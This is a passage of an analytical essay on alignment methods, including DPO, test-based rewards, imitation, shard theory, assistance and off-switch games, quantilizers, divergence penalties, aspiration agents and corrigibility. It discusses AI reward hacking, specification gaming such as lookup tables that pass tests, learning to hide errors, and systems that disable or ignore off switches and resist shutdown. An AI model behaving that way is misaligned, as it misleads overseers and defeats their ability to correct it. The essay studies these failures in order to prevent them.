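In result 1, the probability of A has doubled and that of B has halved, so the formula gives a probability of 2/(2 + 0.5), or 80%, that the teacher will choose A. In result 2, A has fallen to half its original probability and B to an eighth, which also gives 80%, so the loss is the same. Result 1 is optimal for a reward function that scores C below A, and result 2 for one that scores C well above A. The teacher's answer is consistent with both, although the second policy mostly produces C, an explanation that nobody has judged.

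A real network's shared weights make some results more likely than others, but the comparisons don't rule out the bad result. A separate reward model would also have to estimate how good C is. In DPO, that estimate is part of the policy, where it is harder to inspect on its own. Developers have fewer parts to train, but faults are harder to locate. Basic DPO also trains on a fixed set of comparisons, so nobody reviews the new policy's answers and marks down the bad ones.

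This fits the overoptimisation that Rafailov and co-authors found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. The models they used are now old, but the comparisons are ambiguous regardless of the model. DPO also doesn't help when evaluators see only part of the work. If people prefer an installation log with the errors hidden, a model trained with DPO will also learn to hide errors.

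### Programmatic checks

For some tasks, a program can check the result and developers can use the outcome as a reward, so they don't have to train a proxy on human judgements. For example, a program can detect a win in chess, and a test suite can run code on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones.

This kind of check removes the errors that come from learning a proxy, but not the errors in what the sensors pick up, which caused most of the trouble in the tutoring example. A program that counted marks and attendance perfectly would still rate leaking the answers at 8 and mixed teaching at 7.

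A test suite is a proxy in the same way. Suppose a programmer wants a function that calculates train fares, and the suite tests it on three journeys. A system can pass by writing the function, or by writing a table that holds those three fares and returns nothing for any other journey. Turner, on his website TurnTrout, calls the second approach specification gaming and says it happens often in frontier models. Hidden tests and random inputs make a lookup table less likely to pass, but they still check only the properties that somebody thought to test.

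Tests can also reject good work. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 programming problems for comparing AI systems, with automated tests to check each solution. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. It found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, covers the audit on its page *SWE-bench Verified* and rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

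The rate is probably lower for problems outside the audit, since faulty tests are one reason models fail. Even if all the other tests were perfect, the 82 faulty problems would be 16% of the set. People had also examined and used these tests for years. When developers use a faulty test as a reward, a system earns nothing for a correct solution and may instead learn to satisfy an arbitrary detail, such as a function name that isn't in the problem description.

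Checks are most reliable when the rules of the task define success completely. Turner accepts that rewarding wins is a good approach to chess, because the board is fully visible and the winning condition is exact. Computer-checked proofs come close to this standard. Li wrote out the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in a form that let software confirm every step of the reasoning. A person still had to confirm that the formal statement was the theorem people meant, but that is a much smaller job than judging the whole proof. Most of what people want from AI systems has no comparable definition of success.

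### Imitating people

A system that copies people needs neither a utility function nor a score to maximise. Developers record what people do and train the system to predict it. Language models begin this way, by learning to predict human writing, and many developers then train them further on examples of instructions followed well. Turner writes on TurnTrout that the alignment result he is most thankful for is how far this second stage of training generalises.

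Imitation avoids the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found in the chess player's moves. A system can imitate her without working out whether she wants to win or lose, because it only has to move as she would. It also has no reason to search for options that a proxy overrates. It repeats a mistake in the recordings about as often as people made it.

The four tutoring plans show how much this can help. Suppose that 60% of teachers would choose mixed teaching, 30% steady practice and 9% a test drill, while 1% would leak the answers. A perfect imitator would choose the plans with the same frequencies. The average true worth of its choices would be

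0.60 × 9 + 0.30 × 7 + 0.09 × 4 + 0.01 × 0 = 7.86,

and its average regret would be 1.14. The system that maximised the learned proxy had a regret of 9, because it leaked the answers every time. Maximising true worth would do better than either, but the school has no way to do that.

In the same example, the imitator would never choose a fifth plan worth 15 if no teacher had ever thought of it. It also copies the teachers' bad choices. An assistant that picks exactly the moves the chess player would pick doesn't help her. A model that learns from many people can sometimes do better than a typical one of them, because their separate mistakes partly cancel, but it keeps the mistakes that most of them share.

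An imitator also needs examples from the situations it will face. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that small copying errors can grow exponentially in some physical systems, although Foster and colleagues found much better results under other conditions. For tasks that no person can do, there are no expert demonstrations to record. Developers who want better-than-human work therefore have to add a way to distinguish better outputs from worse ones. One option is to generate many imitated answers and pick the best, but this requires a score, which is again a proxy.

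### Shaping values with rewards

Turner objects to a two-part plan described by the researcher Paul Christiano. Developers would first find an objective that captures what people want (outer alignment), then train a system to pursue exactly that objective (inner alignment). *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* argues that both parts are extremely hard and that neither is necessary.

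Turner's *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022) illustrates the argument with a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She could make him care either about working hard or about being judged hard-working. If he cares about her judgement, he has a reason to look for anything that would impress her, such as a convincing forged report. To keep him honest, she would need to judge correctly every plan he could think of. If he cares about the work itself, he has no reason to look for plans she would misjudge.

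Turner draws a similar distinction between a reward and a goal. In training, a reward changes a network so that the computations that led to the reward become more likely. He compares it to a chisel, which shapes a statue but doesn't have to look like it. A dog trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. She doesn't value lifted paws, so it would be a mistake to infer her goal from what she rewards.

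Turner's main evidence is that most people develop decent values from a brain reward system that would be disastrous to maximise. People don't simply try to maximise that system's activity. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not doing so for the reward. Maximising it can have terrible results. Turner cites a medical case from 1986 in which a woman had an electrode in her brain for chronic pain and found the stimulation intensely pleasurable. She spent whole days pressing the button that delivered it, and neglected her family and her health.

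If Turner is right, the fourth premise does not apply to a system with the right kind of values, because the system does not search for errors in them. In shard theory, a person's liking for sweets consists of thousands of small habits, so someone who lost one would still like sweets. An agent that can think about its own thinking would also avoid plans likely to fool it. If it wanted diamonds, it would see that being tricked into believing it had them would lead to fewer diamonds.

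Turner anticipates the objection that he has assumed the agent is already aligned. In the TurnTrout version of the post, he says his point is that describing an agent by its values naturally expresses aligned behaviour, whereas describing it as maximising evaluations does not. This is a reasonable claim about which target to aim for, but it is hard to work out how to reach that target.

One commenter asked Turner how the mother would produce a son who values work rather than one who values her approval. Another suggested that she might get a near miss, a boy who values difficult challenges and enrols in harder and harder courses while his marks fall. Turner answered with a speculative account of training in which developers reward a pretrained model for collecting diamonds, and he admitted that it leaves real questions open. He also doubts that anyone will have a precise theory of which training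 produces which values before it is needed. A reviewer of *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* accepted that rewards shape a system without setting its goal, but concluded that this makes alignment harder, because developers have even less control over what they get.

The reviewer seems right about that, because people can at least read and test a flawed objective before they use it. If rewards only shape values, developers have to predict the result of a long training process and may not find out they were wrong until the system acts.

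Another commenter argued that Turner had only hidden the conflict. Suppose an agent values diamonds, but its concept of a diamond differs slightly from its designer's. If it finds an easy way to make things that only it would call diamonds, it isn't fooling itself, because they meet its own standards. But the designer still gets no diamonds. In a footnote to the post, Turner answers an earlier, similar objection by denying that having different values amounts to searching for errors. A child who prefers mocha to his parent's latte is not looking for drinks that his parent would hate. This answer works for mild differences but is less reassuring for an agent that controls resources people need. Turner agrees that a powerful agent with the wrong values would be a disaster.

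The two kinds of agent are also hard to tell apart. Turner wrote a short sample program for an agent with good values. The program repeatedly changes a plan and keeps any change that a diamond-valuing component scores more highly. A commenter asked why this was not an agent maximising an evaluation. Turner replied that the difference lies partly in training, which would have taught one agent to think of plans for making diamonds and the other to think of plans for fooling an evaluator. After several attempts, he conceded that he did not have a satisfactory definition. His answer makes the agent's safety depend on its training history, so judging that safety again requires knowing what values a given history produces.

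Another objection is that loose, situational values might not last. One commenter expects a highly intelligent agent to study its own habits, work out what they are for and combine them into a single goal, which it would then pursue to extremes. Another replied that people who learn as children not to kill and to be good friends rarely give up those values when they adopt a philosophy. The commenters did not settle the question, which human examples can't answer for much more capable systems.

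More recent evidence supports one part of Turner's view. On TurnTrout, he distinguishes two behaviours that people call reward hacking: finding an unintended way to do well on a task, and pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. Language models often do the first. In an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged Claude towards editing its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This suggests that training with rewards does not automatically produce a system that pursues reward above everything else.

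It does not show that such training produces the values people want, since a system that writes lookup tables to pass its tests has also learned something its developers did not intend. Turner acknowledges that researchers cannot reliably tell why a system acted as it did, because different motives can lead to the same behaviour. He has also withdrawn his 2022 argument that a system was unlikely to become focused on reward because it would know nothing about reward early in training. Language models have read about reward before their training with rewards begins. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely, although he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

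## Using a learned objective while relying on it less

Since nobody can reliably predict which values a given training history will produce, developers may prefer an objective they can at least inspect and correct. They can keep the learned proxy and limit the damage from its errors. Researchers have proposed making the system uncertain about its objective, restricting its search, keeping it close to familiar behaviour, giving it a target to reach instead of a score to maximise, and training it to defer to people.

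### A system that asks first

In an assistance game, a person and an AI system act in the same environment and earn the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on, so the system has to work it out from what she does. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) see this setup as an advantage over RLHF because the system's reward depends on her real goal rather than her feedback, so it gains nothing by fooling her.

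*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small game to study when a system would let a person switch it off. The system can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while the person decides whether to press the switch.

Suppose a tutoring system could post last year's test as practice material. It estimates a 70% chance that the teacher has finished with the questions, which would make posting worth 10, and a 30% chance that she plans to reuse them, which would make it worth −20. Posting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the system asks the teacher first and she decides correctly, the average is 0.7 × 10 = 7. The system therefore asks, even though posting at once is worth more on average than doing nothing.

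Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking is never worse if the person always decides in her own interest, and is strictly better if the system also thinks the action could be either good or bad. But if the teacher gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 7 − 13e, which is still better than posting at once unless e is above 46%.

The result changes if the designers gave the system a wrong prior, meaning the probabilities it starts with. Suppose it is 99% sure that the teacher has finished with the questions. It then values posting at 9.7 and asking at 9.9 − 10.1e, so it won't ask her if it expects her to be wrong more than 2% of the time. A completely certain system has no reason to consult anyone who ever makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where not consulting the passenger is sensible,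 but an overconfident system wouldn't consult a competent adult either.

Designers can't solve this by making the system as uncertain as possible. The same paper shows that a system with too little confidence does less useful work, and that this loss grows with the number of available actions. The model also assumes that the person is the only source of information about the objective. If there were another source, the system might disable the switch, look up the answer and decide for itself.

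Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, worked out what a programming error could do in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), another name for assistance games. In his example, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the system treat the two possible values as 2 and 54. It then takes the risky action whatever the person tells it, because both values are above 1. This loses 50 in 5% of all cases, and the gains in the other cases are too small to make up for it.

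Adding an off switch doesn't help, because a faulty system computes a higher expected reward for ignoring it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the switch, the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown, for an average of 0.9. But if a faulty system can avoid the situations where the switch works, it will, and the average falls below zero again. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small, verified component, not on the designers getting the whole prior and reward model right.

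Even without a programming error, problems can arise when the system and the person observe different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a rational system may disable its off switch when the person knows less than it does, and that giving her more information can backfire. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a system in an assistance game will respect shutdown requests if four conditions hold, including that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the system knows everything she has observed.

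Spizzirri objects instead that these systems allow for uncertainty about which utility function a person has but assume that she has one. Such a system would treat the graduate who cannot rank teaching against engineering as someone whose ranking it has not yet learned, and it might keep asking her for an answer that doesn't exist.

### Assistance games in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only for tiny problems, mostly with ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger game, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. The assistant can't see the plan for the house, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

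A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, probably because its early guesses about the house were usually wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero trains a network to predict the house and the person's next actions, and uses those predictions to plan. With a simulated builder, it did 27% of the building and reduced the builder's actions from 200 to 158.

Participants rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for a human expert. The first assistant could also learn from corrections. When it had built some walls too tall and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

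Laidlaw and colleagues also tested eight models of how people build. Models that assumed people play nearly optimally predicted real players badly and finished houses much too fast. Models that only imitated recordings predicted individual actions well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The most useful models combined imitation with planning. Designers can check a model against recordings before they train an assistant with it, which partly addresses the worry about wrong models of human choice. But the recordings covered only five people, all doing a task with a clear goal.

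The experiment also had an advantage that most real tasks lack, because the program running the game could score every block against the correct house. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to chatbots by having a second language model judge whether the assistant completed the user's task. They expect less deception because the judge would have the task description and be as capable as the assistant. That seems reasonable, but the judge would be another learned proxy, and training would reward any trick that worked on it.

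Recent theory has made assistance games easier to solve, though faster computation doesn't correct a wrong prior. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an exact method for problems where a single step can resolve the system's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that let both the person and the assistant learn, and measures them against a fixed fraction of the reward that the best joint policy would have earned.

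### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply the same idea to a reward function that a designer has written down. They treat it as evidence of what she wanted in the environments she had in mind. The inference assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in training:

P(stated reward, given the true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

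Here V is the average true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing that reward.

Inverse Reward Design gives the example of a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She never thinks about lava, so her reward function gives it a weight of 0. Her training maps contain no lava, so a weight of −10 or 10 would have produced the same behaviour. The robot should therefore not treat the 0 as evidence of what she wants it to do about lava.

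A robot that is uncertain about the reward for crossing lava may still drive into it. If it assigns equal probability to rewards of −10, 0 and 10, the average is 0, and a robot that maximises expected reward will drive straight through. The system in the off-switch game avoided this problem by asking, but this robot can't ask, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it plan for the worst of the plausible reward functions, which makes it go round the lava. This method reliably avoided lava when the robot's sensors had a separate reading for each type of terrain. It did worse when the robot used a classifier trained only on terrain other than lava.

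In another test, two sensors gave matching readings for every terrain in training but conflicting readings for lava. The cautious robot went only to targets that both sensors identified. A tutoring system could use the same approach. Suppose its designers rewarded marks, which matched the results of teachers' interviews with pupils in every case they considered. Rewarding the interview results would have worked equally well in those cases, so a cautious system would avoid a plan such as leaking the answers, which would raise marks but leave pupils doing badly in the interviews. This works only if the system has the interview results. If all its sensors were wrong in the same way, it would have no evidence of a problem.

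This caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. Planning for the worst case also requires something to compare each option with, and the choice of comparison affects the result. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes one approach, which compares the reward of each state with that of a fixed baseline. A more basic limit is that the true reward function, or something close to it, must be among those the robot considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to fixing bad objectives, but the robot would then again need a sensible prior about when to ask.

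### Quantilizers

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, limits the damage from a bad proxy without trying to correct it. It needs a base distribution, B, which gives the probability of each option under some trusted way of acting, such as ordinary human practice. It ranks the options by proxy score and keeps the highest-scoring ones until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction, q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability.

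The definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) makes the guarantee easy to derive. An option that the quantilizer keeps in full has its base probability divided by q, an option at the cut-off gets at most that much, and the rest get nothing. So the probability Q(x) of choosing option x satisfies

Q(x) ≤ B(x)/q.

Now let c(x) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all the options gives

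expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

The designers don't have to know the cost, and the bound holds however large the proxy's errors are, even if they are heavy-tailed.

The tutoring plans have the same invented frequencies among teachers as before: 60% mixed teaching, 30% steady practice, 9% a test drill and 1% leaking the answers. The proxy ranks the leak first and mixed teaching second. With q = 0.5, the quantilizer keeps the leak and most of the mixed teaching, so it leaks the answers 2% of the time.

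| q | Chooses mixed teaching | Leaks the answers | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitates the teachers) | 60% | 1% | 7.86 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% | 8.82 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 8.10 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 50% | 4.50 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 100% | 0 |

A moderate q does better than imitation because the proxy is right about most plans and the quantilizer makes some use of it. A very small q turns the quantilizer into a maximiser. The best value here is about 0.6, but the school would need to know the plans' true worth to find it. Everitt and colleagues studied a similar agent and left open how it could set its own threshold.

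The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, which is safe even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten. But it raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. If one teacher in a hundred leaks answers under today's rules, the rate may differ for a system with access to every school's tests. A doubled risk may also be unacceptable if the outcome is bad enough.

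The bound also weakens over a series of choices. If a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 can double the probability of each one, making the whole sequence up to 1,024 times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing over complete plans would limit the factor to 2, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

The limit on rare options also applies to good ones. If one teacher in a thousand would think of an excellent new plan, the quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses it at most 0.2% of the time. Cross and colleagues favour designs such as quantilizers because of the danger of overoptimisation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that weaker optimisation is unlikely to be worth the lost performance as a safeguard, because it restricts all of a system's planning,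 not just the harmful part. This objection is serious for companies that compete on performance, but less so where people are already satisfied with ordinary good work.

The same document is more positive about restricting how far ahead a system learns to plan. In this kind of training, results beyond a short horizon never change the system's behaviour, so it gets no reward for an early step that sets up a later trick. The document cites Farquhar and co-authors (2025), in which short-horizon training combined with approval of each step avoided multi-step reward hacks, including one in software development. This method still depends on how well the approver judges whether each step is a good idea.

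### Staying near a reference policy

The usual KL penalty keeps a language model close to a reference policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Kwa and colleagues showed that this penalty can fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, because very rare answers can raise the score with almost no increase in divergence.

A different measure of distance makes this trick more expensive. The chi-squared divergence between a new policy π and the reference policy π₀ is

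χ² = Σ π(x)²/π₀(x) − 1,

where the sum runs over all possible answers. In the earlier example with a 1/t² tail, a new model could gain about 20 points from answers above 1,000 or, at a far smaller KL divergence, from much rarer answers above a million. The chi-squared divergence is about 100 in both cases. The model can't make the gain cheaper by using rarer answers.

This distance also gives a guarantee for a proxy that correlates with true value under the reference policy. Cassidy Laidlaw and co-authors studied such correlated proxies in separate work in 2025. Measure the proxy and the true value in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and let r be the (positive) correlation between them. We can then write the proxy as

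P = rU + √(1 − r²) × e,

where the error e has a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with U under the reference policy. Moving to a new policy can raise the average of e by at most √χ², by a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz). Therefore

gain in true value ≥ [gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × √χ²] / r.

Suppose r is 0.8. If training raises the proxy by 0.5 and χ² is 0.25, true value must rise by at least (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5)/0.8 = 0.25. If further training raises the proxy's gain to 0.7 but χ² to 4, the formula no longer rules out a fall in true value, which could be as large as 0.625.

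To use the formula, designers need to estimate the correlation by comparing the proxy with trustworthy judgements of the reference policy's behaviour. This is easier than checking the proxy everywhere, because they only need to sample what the system already does. But if the judges can't see a hidden error, they will overestimate the correlation. The guarantee also compares the new policy only with the reference policy, so it is of little use if the reference policy is bad. And a system that has to stay close to its current behaviour can't move far towards much better behaviour.

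### Targets instead of maxima

In the recommendation example, true utility reached 20 when the proxy was 10, and fell to 14.1 when the system maximized the proxy. A system told to reach a score of 10 and stop could have avoided that fall.

In *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, Heitzig argues that nobody can specify human welfare precisely enough for a powerful system to maximise it safely, so powerful systems should not maximise any objective. His group designs systems that instead satisfy an "aspiration", such as keeping the expected value of some measure within a range. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) covers goals that involve several measures at once.

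The planner works out which expected results would still be possible after each action and uses this to find actions compatible with the aspiration. It then applies general safety criteria, such as how much an action would change the world, and picks at random among the candidates that look fairly safe. It adjusts the aspiration as events turn out better or worse than expected.

Suppose someone asks a robot for a cup of tea. If the robot maximises the probability of success, it has a reason to buy a spare kettle, guard the kitchen and stop anyone from switching it off, since each precaution makes success slightly more likely. If its aspiration is instead a success probability between 90% and 95%, just making the tea may be enough, and the extra precautions could push the probability above that range.

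A commenter on Heitzig's post objects that such an agent still maximises something, since a utility function can describe its behaviour. Heitzig again replies that matching the output of a maximiser is different from being one. A more practical worry is that an agent with a limited goal would maximise its chance of reaching that goal. Heitzig says his group's algorithms aim for a probability of success well below 100%, so that maximisation does not return "through the backdoor".

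That reply deals with the tea, but an aspiration doesn't rule out bad ways of meeting it. Suppose the school asks for an average proxy score of 7. Mixed teaching scores exactly 7, but so does a policy that leaks the answers a third of the time and otherwise chooses steady practice. Somebody has to specify safety criteria that exclude the second policy. Heitzig's group hopes that general criteria will provide most of the safety without much reference to human values, but it's hard to see how a measure such as change to the world would detect a leak.

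Another commenter thinks maximisation is a distraction, because any highly competent agent with the wrong goals is dangerous. To them, a world that is 10% paperclips and otherwise full of things people don't care about is no better than one made entirely of paperclips. Heitzig answers that people might survive in the first world. He also says he has not seen a formal argument that agents that don't maximise would seek power as often as those that do. He claims only that avoiding maximisation is necessary for safety, not that it is sufficient. The design also depends on engineers writing the decision rule by hand, so it is hard to apply to language models, which learn how to make decisions during training.

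Roland Pihlakas makes a related proposal based on homeostasis, the way living things keep temperature, hunger and other needs within a healthy range. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, each objective has a set point, and the penalty for missing it grows with the square of the distance:

reward = −[w₁(x₁ − t₁)² + w₂(x₂ − t₂)² + …]

Here x is the current level of an objective, t is its set point and w is its importance. With equal weights, missing one set point by 4 gives a penalty of 16, while missing two by 2 each gives a total penalty of 8. The agent therefore works on whichever objective is furthest from its set point instead of pushing one to an extreme. The penalty is the same for overshooting as for undershooting, so an agent asked for 100 paperclips has no reason to make a million.

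Unlike Heitzig's design, this still gives the agent a function to maximise, and the agent can find it hard to be certain that it has reached the maximum. An agent that has made 100 paperclips but is unsure of its count, with a standard deviation of 1, expects a penalty of 1. Recounting would reduce the expected penalty, so the agent has a small incentive to keep checking. Pihlakas warns that an AI might similarly use vast resources to confirm that it is safe, and recommends diminishing returns for safety checks too. The set points also have to be chosen somehow. If the school sets a target for average marks and the system can reach it by leaking the answers, the target limits how much the system will leak but gives it no reason to avoid leaking.

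### Deference as the only aim

A system is corrigible if it lets people correct it, change it or shut it down. The enchanted brooms in *Fantasia* are not corrigible, because they keep fetching water after Mickey Mouse tells them to stop. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes making corrigibility the system's only goal. In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he described a corrigible agent as one that keeps the person it works for informed and able to fix its mistakes, even as it becomes more powerful than that person.

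Earlier proposals usually gave a system some other goal and added corrigibility as a constraint. Harms thinks this fails because almost any other goal gives the system a reason to resist shutdown. A system whose goal is to cure cancer, for example, can't pursue it while switched off. Without the other goal, the system would not have this reason to resist.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also argues that mixing the goals causes trouble, but it proposes a different solution. It proves that no agent that maximises the discounted sum of a single reward can meet all five of a standard set of corrigibility criteria in every environment in a class where the agent can, among other things, be shut down or tamper with its reward. The proof would also apply to Harms's aim if developers expressed it as a single reward. The paper instead proposes several separate rewards in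 a strict order of priority, with safety first and the task last. But with a strict order, as Pihlakas points out, a system may accept extreme losses on everything ranked lower.

Corrigibility as a sole aim still needs most of the chain. Someone has to define what keeping a person in control means, which is a narrower question than what people value but still has hard cases. For example, a system that explains a decision persuasively may be informing its user or manipulating her. Developers then have to train the system on examples, and their evidence is again limited to what evaluators can see. They can easily mistake a user who feels in control for one who is, just as they can mistake the appearance of understanding for understanding.

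Harms accepts that training would produce a system that cares about proxies for corrigibility, but he hopes a near miss would be good enough. A roughly corrigible system might still look for its own flaws and report them, and people could use those reports to make it more corrigible. Each round of correction would then reduce the error left by the previous one. This is the main advantage of corrigibility over other aims, because a system with a slightly wrong goal of another kind would have a reason to hide the flaw.

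The correction works only if the first version is close enough, and nobody knows how close that is. Harms imagines a system that is 99% corrigible but cares 1% about paperclips, and he told Wiblin that nobody knows which part would win. He thinks the system must not become much more capable than people while they are still correcting it. He calls the project extremely dangerous, would rather the world slowed down, and says there has been essentially no experimental work on it.

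The step from values to a utility function also remains, and the people who give the orders now have to do it. If a head teacher tells a perfectly corrigible tutoring system to leak the answers, it may warn her about the consequences, but it will leak them if she insists.
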